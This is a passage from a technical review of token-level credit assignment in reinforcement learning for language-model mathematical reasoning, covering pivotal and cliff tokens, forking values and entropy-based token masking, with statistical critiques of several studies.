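The main example is a solution that GPT-4o wrote to a MATH problem, with 529 rollouts after each token to estimate the chance of success. That chance was 0.31 at the start. It rose sharply when the model wrote "negative", a token with a probability of 0.31, instead of "product", which had 0.66. Later it fell sharply when the model wrote "(a", with a probability of 0.12, instead of "(b", with 0.88. The solution also contained many less likely tokens that had little effect on the chance of success.

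Calculated from the probabilities, the entropy was at least 0.74 nats at the position of "negative", above the 0.672 threshold for high-entropy tokens, but only about 0.37 nats at the position of "(a". A filter with that threshold would therefore have discarded "(a", a pivotal token. Because the solution ended correctly, a method that rewards every token in it would have made "(a" more likely, although that token had reduced the chance of success.

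Abdin and colleagues found that pivotal tokens are often not mistakes. In one algebra problem, the model could cross-multiply or multiply both sides by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but the model succeeded more often when it cross-multiplied. Whether a token is pivotal depends on how well the model can continue from it, and a different model might handle both methods equally well.

The search can miss pivotal tokens because it compares only the ends of a segment. If one token raises the success probability from 0.3 to 0.7 and a later one lowers it to 0.35, the ends differ by only 0.05 and the search stops. Abdin and colleagues note that the search is guaranteed to find every pivotal token only if the success probability moves almost entirely in one direction throughout the response.

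That condition often fails. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured the probability of success along correct solutions to the 2024 AIME, using 128 rollouts per point. Depending on the model, only 15% to 45% of the solutions counted as monotonic, meaning that the probability never dropped substantially. Between 36% and 62% contained a very sharp rise within a short stretch of text. Some of these rises occurred at recognizable insights, such as noticing that a problem was symmetric in $x$ and $y$, and others at calculations that looked routine.

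Microsoft used the search to create training data for its phi-4 model. Each item contains the text before a pivotal token, one next token that raises the chance of a correct answer and one that lowers it. Training on these pairs, with a small share of other data, raised the model's score on the science benchmark GPQA from 47.3% to 53.6% and on MATH from 77.1% to 80.5%. Microsoft did not compare them with pairs from ordinary positions, so the gain may not come from the choice of positions.

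### Sudden drops

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) made the largest token-by-token count in *Cliff Tokens*. Seven models with up to 8 billion parameters each wrote one response to each of 230 mathematics problems: 100 from GSM1K, 100 from MATH-500 and 30 from the 2025 AIME. The researchers then ran 64 rollouts after every token in the 1,610 responses to estimate the probability of success, stopping early on a response if the estimate stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row.

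A cliff token is one that lowers the estimate by more than an adaptive threshold:

$$\hat V_{t-1} - \hat V_t > 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat V_{t-1}(1-\hat V_{t-1})}{64} + \frac{\hat V_t(1-\hat V_t)}{64}}$$

Here $\hat V_{t-1}$ and $\hat V_t$ are the estimates before and after the token. The square root is the standard error of their difference, so the required drop is larger where the estimates are noisier. The required drop ranges from 0.18 to 0.24. The rule excludes tokens that raise the success probability.

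Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens, an average of 0.44 per response, with averages for individual models ranging from 0.31 to 0.55. Only 358 responses (22%) contained any, with about two each. A response cannot contain a cliff if its success probability never reaches 0.18, and the probability stayed below that level in 52.5% of Llama-3.2-1B's wrong answers.

To test whether these tokens cause failures, Ko and colleagues took the wrong responses with at least one cliff and ran new rollouts from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, the average pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, was 0.60 without the token (95% interval 0.47 to 0.72) and 0.23 with it (0.15 to 0.33), based on 21 responses. Without the token, at least one of 64 attempts succeeded for every response in every setting.

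In 18 of 19 comparisons, starting before the first cliff also led to more correct answers than starting before Lin and colleagues' critical token. This fits the definitions, since a cliff can mark the start of a decline, while a critical token marks its end.

A response can still reach the correct answer after a cliff, as 32.4% of the 358 affected responses did. In one AIME solution by Qwen3-4B, the success probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and from 0.44 to 0.16 at another, neither of which was the miscalculated number itself. The probability then rose to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

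Ko and colleagues divide cliffs into three types. In a deterministic cliff, the model writes its most likely token, which has a probability above 0.99. In an uncertain cliff, it also writes its most likely token, but the entropy at that position is higher. In a sampled-off cliff, the model samples a token other than the most likely one.

| Model | Deterministic, share of cliffs (of all tokens) | Uncertain, share of cliffs (of all tokens) | Sampled-off, share of cliffs (of all tokens) |
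|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% (69.1%) | 34.4% (27.8%) | 17.7% (3.1%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% (73.9%) | 36.1% (23.6%) | 19.4% (2.5%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% (64.3%) | 41.9% (32.2%) | 28.2% (3.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% (66.8%) | 25.2% (28.3%) | 52.8% (4.8%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16.8% (73.5%) | 25.3% (22.4%) | 54.7% (4.0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.0% (74.3%) | 28.8% (22.0%) | 62.2% (3.6%) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2% (77.6%) | 29.8% (19.7%) | 21.4% (2.7%) |

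Sampled-off tokens are 6 to 17 times as common among cliffs as among all tokens. For Qwen3-8B, Ko and colleagues replaced each of the 17 sampled-off cliffs with the model's most likely token, and the success probability rose in 15 cases. Those 15 cliffs were bad luck, since the model had given a better token a higher probability than the one sampled.

Deterministic cliffs make up about 29% of the total, but a token with a probability above 0.99 cannot lower the true success probability by more than 0.01. Ko and colleagues attribute these cliffs to shared biases within a model family, partly because Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B almost always choose the same token at these positions. However, two competent models will agree on almost any near-certain token, so their agreement doesn't show that the token is harmful.

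Deterministic cliffs also helped less in training. Ko and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs that each matched a cliff token with a better alternative. Pairs from uncertain cliffs raised its MATH-500 score from 48.1% to 50.8%, while pairs from deterministic cliffs raised it only to 48.5%.

### Whether pivotal tokens are the uncertain ones

The shares in the table suggest that entropy helps to find pivotal tokens but is not enough to identify them. Cliffs are more likely than ordinary tokens to occur where the model is uncertain. But a quarter to a third of all tokens in these responses are above the entropy cutoff of 0.056 nats, and hardly any of those are cliffs.

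*TIDE* (2026), a credit-assignment method, provides further evidence that entropy helps identify pivotal tokens. It scores each token by multiplying another signal, the token's "deviation", by a power of its entropy. This score identified pivotal tokens better than chance and better than deviation alone. Perturbing the 5% of tokens with the highest scores lowered accuracy by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 3.2 points for a random 5%. Because the experiment perturbed the whole group at once, it cannot show how many of those tokens mattered individually.

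*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) tracked how the probabilities of possible final answers changed over the course of many responses, and found large differences between responses with similar entropy profiles and the same final answer. The model may settle on an answer early in one response and switch between answers several times in another, even if its uncertainty about the next token is similar in both.

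The strongest claim against entropy comes from a study of on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes responses and learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token. In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) selected 200 token types on which a 4-billion-parameter student still disagreed with its teacher after training. They banned one type at a time from the student's entire output and measured the change in accuracy. They called a type a pillar if banning it lowered accuracy by at least one percentage point and a statistical test supported the drop.

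Seven types (3.5%) were pillars on MATH-500, three (1.5%) were pillars on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and none were pillars on both. The effect of a ban did not correlate with the student's or the teacher's entropy (all correlations were below 0.07 in absolute value). Jiang and colleagues conclude that pillar tokens are not forking tokens.

The experiment provides too little support for this conclusion. With 200 tests at the 5% level, about ten types per benchmark should pass by chance, and fewer than ten did. No single type remained significant after Jiang and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. They rely instead on all ten significant effects being negative, which would have a probability of about 0.002 if each direction were equally likely and the tests were independent. But every test on a benchmark used the same baseline accuracy, so overestimating it would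 push all the effects on that benchmark in the negative direction. The pillars on MATH-500 also include "tech" and "arms", which are unlikely to be essential for competition mathematics. If most of the measured effects are noise, they will not correlate with entropy or any other property of the tokens.

The study also tested token types rather than individual positions. Banning "certain" everywhere removes it from both decisive and trivial places, and the model can often use a synonym. A word that is unnecessary in general can still be pivotal at one point in one solution. The lack of a correlation across 200 types is therefore weak evidence about whether high-entropy positions are pivotal in RLVR.

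### What a count of pivotal tokens depends on

The number of cliffs depends heavily on the threshold. When Ko and colleagues raised the base threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, the number of cliffs in the same 1,610 responses fell from 709 to 202. It fell to 120 at 0.3 and to 80 at 0.4. The rate therefore drops from almost one cliff per two responses to one per 20.

The number of rollouts matters just as much. Suppose that the success probability is exactly 0.5 throughout a 1,000-token response, so that it contains no pivotal tokens. If researchers compare neighboring estimates and count every change of at least 0.2, binomial sampling alone produces these results:

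| Rollouts per position | Standard error of a difference | False pivotal tokens per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | about 450 |
| 30 | 0.13 | about 155 |
| 64 | 0.09 | about 27 |
| 128 | 0.06 | about 1 |
| 529 | 0.03 | practically none |

The 529 rollouts in the phi-4 example are thus ample, and 64 are too few for a fixed threshold of 0.2. Studies of whole reasoning steps often use even fewer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, uses 4 to 16 rollouts per estimate. Such studies compare fewer positions, but each comparison is much less reliable.

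The adaptive threshold for cliff tokens reduces the number of false cliffs but does not eliminate them. At a constant success probability of 0.5, it still produces about three per 1,000 tokens, though far fewer when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Errors at this rate can matter because responses average only 0.44 cliffs each.

Ko and colleagues' data suggest that many cliffs are overestimated or false. Every cliff had a measured drop of at least 0.18. When they ran new rollouts before and after the first cliff in each response, the average difference was about 0.23 in the 242 wrong responses but only 0.11 in the 116 correct ones. Chance helped select the original drops but did not bias the new rollouts, so part of the original drops must have been noise. When they compared positions four tokens apart instead of one, they found only 40.7% of the cliffs. They attribute this to real recoveries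 within those few tokens, but unlucky estimates could produce the same pattern.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) examined rollout noise in *Forking Fast*. They analyzed 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 rollouts for each probable next token, and up to 1,000 for two questions. As the number of rollouts $N$ grew, the differences between repeated estimates shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, as pure sampling noise would. The apparently erratic curves became smooth almost everywhere, and sharp changes remained at only a few positions. Thirty-five questions had a change of at least 0.15 in the outcome distribution, and 21 had one of at least 0.20. Measuring positions farther apart saves computation but blurs these changes, and the analysis effectively missed them when the spacing was 32 tokens or more.

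The better-measured curves therefore support the earlier studies' main finding that the chance of a correct answer is steady or drifts slowly over most of a response and changes abruptly at only a few tokens, if any. These tokens are much rarer than high-entropy tokens. A 500-token response has about 100 tokens in the top 20% by entropy, but the responses in the cliff study contained fewer than one cliff on average. The studies that compared pivotal tokens with visible mistakes found that the two often differ.

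A response can have few abrupt changes in its success probability and still depend on many choices. A correct response that starts with a success probability of 0.31 has to gain 0.69. If the probability never falls, there is room for at most three gains of 0.2 or more, however the model reasons. The same increase could also come from 69 tokens that add 0.01 each, and any method with a threshold above 0.01 would then report no pivotal tokens. The number of pivotal tokens found also depends on which questions are searched. Abdin and colleagues searched only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare in very easy and very hard ones.

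The counts also come from much shorter responses than the ones that motivate the question. Ko and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens on GSM1K, 2,048 on MATH-500 and 8,192 on the AIME, and turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning. They kept responses short because the computation grows with the square of the length. With $N$ rollouts after each of $L$ tokens, the model has to generate about $NL^2/2$ tokens. Their study took 4,047 A100 GPU-hours. At 64 rollouts per position, a single 10,000-token response would require about 3.2 billion tokens.

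## Forking value: uncertainty and consequence in one measure

Entropy can be high at a position where every continuation leads to the same answer, and the number of pivotal tokens depends on how large a change a study requires. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure that includes the effect on the answer and needs no threshold. The forking value of a position is the variance of the success probability over the tokens that the model might write there:

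$$\nu_t = \sum_x \pi(x\mid s_t)\,\big(Q(s_t,x)-V(s_t)\big)^2$$

In the earlier example with even odds, "so" has an advantage of −0.2 and "but" has an advantage of +0.2, so the forking value is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If both words led to success equally often, the forking value would be zero.

### Why forking values add up to a fixed total

The main result in *CreditFilter* is that the forking values in a response add up, on average, to a number that depends only on how often the model solves the problem. The proof takes five steps, with $V_t$ short for $V(s_t)$:

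1. The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after it, weighted by the probability of each token. The change $\delta_t = V_{t+1}-V_t$ is therefore zero on average. A quantity with this property is called a martingale, and the standard example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game.
2. Over a whole response, the changes add up to $R - V_1$, the telescoping sum from *OPPO*.
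3. Square both sides and average over all responses to the problem. The left side is now the average of $(\sum_t\delta_t)^2$, which consists of the squares $\delta_t^2$ and the products $\delta_t\delta_u$ of changes at different positions. The right side is the variance of the reward, $V_1(1-V_1)$.
4. The products average to zero. When the model writes the later token, the earlier change has already happened, and the later change is zero on average whatever the earlier one was.
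5. Only the squares remain, and the average of $\delta_t^2$ at a position is its forking value.

The result is

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\nu_t] = V_1(1-V_1).$$

For example, suppose a model picks one of two methods with even odds. The first always works, and the second works only if the model later gets a digit right, which it does half the time. The initial success probability is 0.75, so the variance of the reward is $0.75\times0.25=0.1875$. The choice of method changes the success probability to 1 or 0.5, so its forking value is 0.0625. The digit has a forking value of 0.25 but appears in only half of the responses, so it adds 0.125. The total is 0.1875, which equals the variance of the reward.

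The identity fixes the average total for each problem and policy, but the total for a single response can be higher or lower. It is 0.0625 for responses that use the first method and 0.3125 for those that use the second.

Forking value also determines how much credit a token should get. Zhao and colleagues prove that the average change in success probability at a position is $\nu_t/V_t$ among responses that end correctly and $-\nu_t/(1-V_t)$ among those that end incorrectly. For "so" and "but", these averages are +0.08 and −0.08. A position with no forking value should get no credit in either case. If the model always or never solves a problem, the whole budget is zero, and so are GRPO's advantages.

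### Fork probability and fork consequence

A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. If both draws produce the same token, the difference is zero, so only pairs of different tokens contribute. The forking value is therefore a product:

$$\nu = C\kappa,\qquad C = 1-\sum_k \pi_k^2,\qquad \kappa = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_K-Q_L)^2 \mid K\neq L\big]$$

Here $K$ and $L$ are the two draws. The fork probability $C$ is the chance that they differ, and it follows directly from the next-token probabilities. The fork consequence $\kappa$ is half the average squared gap in success probability when they do differ, and estimating it requires rollouts. The three positions from the problem about numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 5 have the same entropy and the same fork probability, so only the consequence separates them:

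| Choice | Entropy | Fork probability | Fork consequence | Forking value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy: "count", "subtract" or "list" | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
| Content: "4", "5" or "3" | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.291 | 0.181 |
| Wording: "so", "thus" or "hence" | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 |

The fork probability, $1-\sum_k\pi_k^2$, is exactly the average over draws of Li and colleagues' formula for how strongly a token pushes on the network's scores. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* derives the same expression by averaging the size of the update to the sampled token's score. Training therefore pushes equally hard, on average, at all three positions in the table, but the push on "so", "thus" and "hence" is only noise.

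Since success probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the consequence is at most ½. Zhao and colleagues derive a chain of limits from this:

$$\nu \;\le\; \tfrac{C}{2} \;\le\; 1-\pi_{\max} \;\le\; C \;\le\; H,$$

where $\pi_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token. As the entropy approaches zero, the forking value must do so too. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* proves a counterpart in terms of information: what the next token reveals about the reward, on average, cannot exceed the token's entropy. Both results are ceilings. If a model writes two random bits and only the second determines the reward, both positions have an entropy of 0.693, but their forking values are 0 and 0.25.

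The ceiling alone also cannot rule out that near-certain tokens together account for most of the budget. About half of the tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample had an entropy below 0.01 nats, which limits each one's forking value to 0.005. For 5,000 such tokens in a 10,000-token response, these limits add up to 25, a hundred times the largest possible budget.

### How many large choices fit into the budget

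The budget is largest, at 0.25, when the model solves a problem half the time. The table gives the greatest average number of even choices that fit, depending on how far each one moves the success probability:

| Change in success probability | Forking value | Most choices if $V_1=0.5$ | Most choices if $V_1=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 0.04 | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| ±0.1 | 0.01 | 25 | 9 |
| ±0.01 | 0.0001 | 2,500 | 900 |
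| ±0.005 | 0.000025 | 10,000 | 3,600 |

A response therefore contains at most about six even choices of ±0.2 on average, whether it has 500 tokens or 50,000. The same limit applies to uneven choices if one counts the changes that actually happen, so on average at most 6.25 written tokens can move the success probability by 0.2 or more. This limit on pivotal tokens is mathematical and holds for every model.

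The budget still allows many positions where the model could go wrong. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of choosing a bad alternative at some position, and that this would lower the success probability by 0.5. The position's forking value is about 0.0025, so a hundred such positions fit into the budget. On average, the model would make about one of these mistakes per response.

A response can also satisfy the budget without any pivotal tokens. If each token moves the success probability up or down by 0.005, a response that starts at 0.5 needs 10,000 tokens on average to reach 0 or 1. The outcome is then the sum of thousands of small changes, and the decision horizon is as long as the response. The identity holds equally well for six large choices and 10,000 tiny ones, so only measurement can show which case occurs.

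### The measured forking spectrum

Zhao and colleagues measured forking values in responses that Qwen3-8B-Base wrote to mathematics problems from the DAPO training set. They ranked the tokens of each response by entropy and estimated the average forking value at different ranks, which they call the forking spectrum. They did this twice:

- The four-branch measurement covered 294 correct and 672 wrong responses, with 24 positions in each. At every position, the researchers took the token that the model had written and its three most likely alternatives, and ran eight continuations from each.
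- The full-support measurement covered 400 correct and 400 wrong responses. It took between two and six of the most likely tokens at each position, plus two random draws from the rest of the vocabulary, and ran 48 continuations from each. It required 3.58 million continuations with almost three billion tokens.

Both estimators subtract the variance that rollout noise adds. Individual estimates can therefore be negative, but noise does not inflate the averages. Weighting each band's average by its share of the tokens gives these shares of the total forking value:

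| Most uncertain tokens | Four-branch, correct | Four-branch, wrong | Full-support, correct | Full-support, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.25% | – | – | 7% | 7% |
| Top 2.5% | 27% | 16% | 25% | 29% |
| Top 10% | 50% | 34% | 46% | 60% |
| Top 20% | 68% | 63% | 62% | 82% |

The top 20% of tokens by entropy hold roughly two thirds of the forking value in correct responses, and the top 10% hold half of it. This is good evidence against the version of the diffuse picture in which all tokens matter equally, but about a third of the value still lies outside the top 20%.

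Most of the concentration comes from the fork probability. In correct responses, this probability halves with every 11% of tokens down the ranking, and in wrong ones with every 15.5%. The consequence is roughly constant over most of the range where the researchers could measure it well. It is higher in the top 0.25% of tokens, about two per response, where in correct responses it is about six times its average between the top 2.5% and the top 20%. But because these tokens are so few, they hold only about 7% of the total.

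Wrong responses have a higher fork probability than correct ones at almost every rank, but only about a third of the consequence. A likely reason is that their extra uncertainty comes after an error has already made success unlikely. *ACPO* (2026) compares correct and wrong responses to the same AIME problems and finds that their entropy is similar until the first error, then rises in the wrong ones. Forking value can never exceed $V_t(1-V_t)$, which is small when success is unlikely, so these later tokens can be uncertain and still have little effect on the outcome.

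It is harder to tell from the averages how many tokens are pivotal. The average forking value is 0.0082 in the top 0.25% of tokens in correct responses, which corresponds to a typical change of about ±0.09. Over the whole top 20%, it is 0.001, or about ±0.03. In a response of about 800 tokens, the top 0.25% is two tokens and the top 20% is 160. The average over those 160 could come from 160 changes of ±0.03, none of them pivotal, or from four pivotal changes of ±0.2 and 156 tokens that have no effect.

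The few sharp changes in the high-resolution curves from Bigelow and colleagues suggest a mixture. But sampling noise made two measurements of the same curve differ by about 0.045, even with 200 rollouts per branch. A success probability that moves randomly by ±0.005 at every token would typically need about 80 tokens to change by that much. The smooth stretches between the sharp changes may therefore contain many choices that are too small to detect individually.

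### Noise and other models

The four-branch estimates add up to 2.4 times the budget in correct responses and 3.0 times in wrong ones. One possible reason is that the method treats the four branches as the whole distribution, although they cover only 69% and 48% of the probability among the most uncertain 2.5% of tokens. Another is that it counts continuations that reach the length limit as wrong, and at least one continuation reached the limit at more than a third of the positions. Counting these continuations as correct, or dropping those positions, changed the average consequence by up to a factor of 1.5. Zhao and colleagues point out that a constant factor would not affect the shape of the spectrum, but the shares in the table would still be inaccurate if the excess varies with rank.

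The full-support measurement avoids the first problem, but its estimates outside the top 20% are imprecise. In correct responses, the band between the top 30% and the top 40% holds about a fifth of the total forking value, and the 95% interval for its average runs from 0.0001 to 0.0016. If the other bands are held fixed, the top 20%'s share of the total is 75% at the lower end of that interval and 47% at the upper end.

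The researchers also applied the four-branch method to seven other models, with 120 responses each (60 for Qwen3-32B):

| Model | Share of tokens over which fork probability halves | Average forking value × 1,000, top 10% | Next 30% | Below the top 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.1% | 0.65 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.6% | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 0.31 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
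| Qwen3-14B-Base | 10.8% | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.1% | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.1% | 0.41 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.7% | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The fork probability falls steeply with rank in all the models, though much more slowly in the Llama model. The forking values are far less certain. For Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model in which Wang and colleagues found the 0.672 threshold, the average forking value is slightly higher in the next 30% of tokens than in the top 10%, which would leave the top 10% with only about a quarter of the total. The interval for how fast this model's forking value declines with rank is wide enough to include almost no decline. The claim that a tenth of the tokens hold half of the forking value is therefore supported only by the correct responses of a single base model.

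Training also changes the pattern. As Zhao and colleagues trained a model with their own method, uncertainty became more concentrated in its correct responses, where the fork probability eventually halved over about 5% of the tokens. In wrong responses, uncertainty became less concentrated at most checkpoints, and the corresponding figure reached about 34%. The researchers tracked only the fork probability, so they don't know whether the consequence changed too.

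### A test of deterministic cliffs

The relation between certainty and consequence also makes it possible to test the deterministic cliffs found by Ko and colleagues, at which the model wrote its most likely token with a probability above 0.99. Let $p$ be this probability and $Q$ the success probability after the token. Even if every alternative always succeeded, the success probability before the token would be only $pQ+(1-p)$. The drop is therefore at most

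$$pQ+(1-p)-Q = (1-p)(1-Q) < 0.01,$$

whereas a cliff requires a measured drop of at least 0.18.

The sampling settings lower the limit from 0.01 to zero. Ko and colleagues generated both the responses and the rollouts with top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a cutoff. The cutoff was 0.8 for the Qwen3 models, 0.9 for the Llama models and 0.95 for Gemma. At a deterministic cliff, the most likely token's probability exceeds the cutoff on its own, so the model always samples that token. Rollouts started just before the token therefore follow the same distribution as rollouts started just after it, and their true success rates are identical.

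Chance is enough to explain the measured drops. Ko and colleagues tested every token without correcting for the number of tests. Chance produces about three false cliffs per 1,000 tokens at a success probability of 0.5, and still about one per 1,000 at 0.2 or 0.8. Ko and colleagues found about 207 deterministic cliffs in 1,610 responses, or 0.13 per response. That many would arise by chance if responses averaged 43 near-certain tokens at a success probability near 0.5, and most tokens in these responses are near-certain.

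Rollout noise doesn't depend on how certain the model was, so it must also have produced false cliffs at uncertain positions. Near-certain tokens are 69.1% of Qwen3-8B's output and should account for about the same share of its false cliffs. Of its 96 cliffs, 46 are deterministic, which implies that about 67 are false. The table repeats this calculation for each model. The last column gives the average drop in Ko and colleagues' new rollouts around the first cliff in each response.

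| Model | Cliffs found | Estimated false cliffs | Average drop in new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 67 (69%) | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 43 (60%) | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 49 (58%) | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 58 (46%) | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 42 (33%) | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 22 (23%) | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 13 (12%) | 0.26 |

The estimate of false cliffs did not use the new rollouts, yet the two columns agree well. The models with the most false cliffs have the smallest real drops. About 294 of the 709 cliffs would be false, which leaves roughly one real cliff per four responses. The estimate is approximate because it assumes that near-certain tokens are as common where the success probability is close to 0.5 as elsewhere.

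Within the Qwen3 and Llama families, deterministic cliffs make up a larger share in larger models, and Ko and colleagues conclude that scaling shifts failures from unlucky sampling to deterministic errors. But false cliffs could also explain this trend. If larger models have fewer real cliffs, false ones will make up a larger share of the total even if the nature of the errors stays the same.

### Confident errors

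A near-certain token can't be a cliff, but it can be wrong. Suppose the model writes "7" with a probability of 0.999 where the correct digit is "3". It never succeeds after "7" and succeeds 90% of the time after "3". The fork consequence is 0.405, close to the maximum of 0.5, but the fork probability is only 0.002, so the forking value is about 0.0008. The success probability barely falls at this token, because it was already below 0.001. If the model makes the same mistake in every attempt, the success probability was that low from the first token.

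Such a low value is appropriate for a method that learns only from the model's own attempts. In a group of 16 responses that all reach this point, the chance that at least one contains the "3" is about 1.6%, so training would rarely reveal that it works. But this also means that forking value covers only choices between options that the current policy is reasonably likely to sample. If a solution requires a step that the model almost never writes, a decision horizon calculated from forking values would not include it.

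It is less clear how common confident errors are. In a student blog post, *Beyond the Fork*, Cui (2025) looked for tokens where Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was confident but the stronger Qwen3-8B strongly disagreed. Among more than 300,000 tokens from difficult MATH-500 problems, these "silent errors" made up a larger share of tokens in responses that reached a wrong answer. But several of the most extreme cases were formatting tokens, such as the bracket that opens a formula, and the larger model may only have had a different style. Cui did not test whether replacing the silent errors improved the answers.

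*Overconfident Errors Need Stronger Correction* (2026) reports that overconfident incorrect responses accumulate during RLVR because training sometimes reinforces them. The paper measures confidence over whole responses, so it doesn't identify the tokens responsible.

*ACPO* proposes concentrating the penalty for a failed response on its confident tokens, whereas CreditFilter concentrates it on the uncertain ones. The formula for average credit assigns almost no blame to a near-certain token when it is compared with what the model would otherwise have written. Penalizing that token may still help if it makes the model less certain, because the model would then begin to try alternatives and training could test whether they work.

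## Learning signal: what training on only the uncertain tokens shows

Forking values identify the choices that affect the answer, but not the tokens a model has to learn from. To test which tokens those are, researchers mask some tokens so that they don't contribute to the update, train as usual on the rest, and compare the resulting accuracy. Some algebra helps interpret the results, because it shows that near-certain tokens contribute little to the update even without a mask.

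### How hard each token pushes before any masking

When the model draws the token $x$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the score $z_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ln p_x}{\partial z_j} = \mathbb{1}[j=x]-p_j.$$

Before the advantage multiplies it, the push on the drawn token's score is therefore $1-p_x$, and the push on every other token's score is minus that token's own probability. The squared length of this gradient is the measure of the push that Li and colleagues use:

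$$(1-p_x)^2+\sum_{j\neq x}p_j^2 = 1-2p_x+\sum_j p_j^2.$$

Weighting each possible draw by its probability gives the fork probability:

$$\sum_x p_x\Big(1-2p_x+\sum_j p_j^2\Big)=1-\sum_j p_j^2=C.$$

For two simple positions the numbers are:

| Probabilities | Squared length, likelier token drawn | Squared length, other token drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.0002 | 1.96 | 0.0198 |
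| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On average, the even split pushes the model about 25 times as hard as the near-certain position does. The formula does not include success probabilities, so this ratio is the same whether the token decides the answer or is a comma. At the near-certain position, 99% of the average comes from the one draw in a hundred that produces the unlikely token.

We can use the fork probabilities that Zhao and colleagues measured on Qwen3-8B-Base to estimate how much of this push a mask removes. If we multiply each entropy band's fork probability by its share of the tokens, the top 20% of tokens by entropy account for about 75% of the expected squared gradient on the scores in correct responses and 59% in wrong ones. Masking the other 80% of tokens is therefore a milder intervention than it sounds, because it removes only about 25% of the squared gradient in correct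 responses and 41% in wrong ones.

### The 80/20 experiments

Wang and colleagues multiplied each token's term in the DAPO objective by $\mathbb{1}[H_{i,t}\ge\tau_\rho]$, which sets the term to zero if the token's entropy is below $\tau_\rho$, and left the rest of the objective unchanged. They set the threshold $\tau_\rho$ so that a chosen share $\rho$ of the tokens in a batch, 20% in the main runs, would meet it. Because the same threshold applies to every response in the batch, a high-entropy response can keep far more than 20% of its tokens and a low-entropy one far fewer.

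The researchers trained three Qwen3 base models on DAPO's mathematics problems, with and without the mask, and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks with 16 responses per question:

| Base model | AIME 2024, all tokens → top 20% | AIME 2025 | Average of six benchmarks | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 | 5,849 → 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
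| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 | 4,022 → 5,508 |

The largest model, with 32B parameters, gained 7.71 points on the 2024 AIME and 11.04 on the 2025 AIME, while the smallest hardly changed. Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so 11 points is about three questions. On the other four benchmarks, the 32B model gained between 0.1 and 2.9 points.

Training the 8B model on only the 10%, 20% or 50% of tokens with the highest entropy led to about the same accuracy. Training it on only the 80% with the lowest entropy lowered its accuracy substantially. With the two larger models, training on the top 10% was slightly worse than training on the top 20%, and training on all tokens was clearly worse.

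The small gradients of near-certain tokens should not be enough to explain the bottom-80% result. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, and Zhao and colleagues prove that multiplying all the gradients by a constant therefore leaves the update unchanged, as long as gradient clipping is inactive. If Wang and colleagues used such an optimizer, the bottom-80% run took steps of ordinary size in a less useful direction. That would make its result better evidence for the importance of uncertain tokens than the success of the top 20%.

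Wang and colleagues trained the 32B model on math problems but also tested it on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The versions trained on only the 10% and 20% of tokens with the highest entropy again did better than the one trained on all tokens. Raising the length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens increased the masked model's score on the 2024 AIME from 63.5 to 68.1, but they raised the limit only for that model, so the gain may not be due to the mask.

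The one test outside the Qwen family provides weak evidence. Llama-3.1-8B solved only about 1% of the training problems and often repeated itself, so the researchers first trained it to imitate 10,000 correct responses from Qwen3-32B and used the remaining 7,398 problems for reinforcement learning. The version trained on only the uncertain tokens scored higher on the 2024 AIME, but both versions scored so low that Wang and colleagues call the result less convincing.

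### A random fifth of the tokens works almost as well

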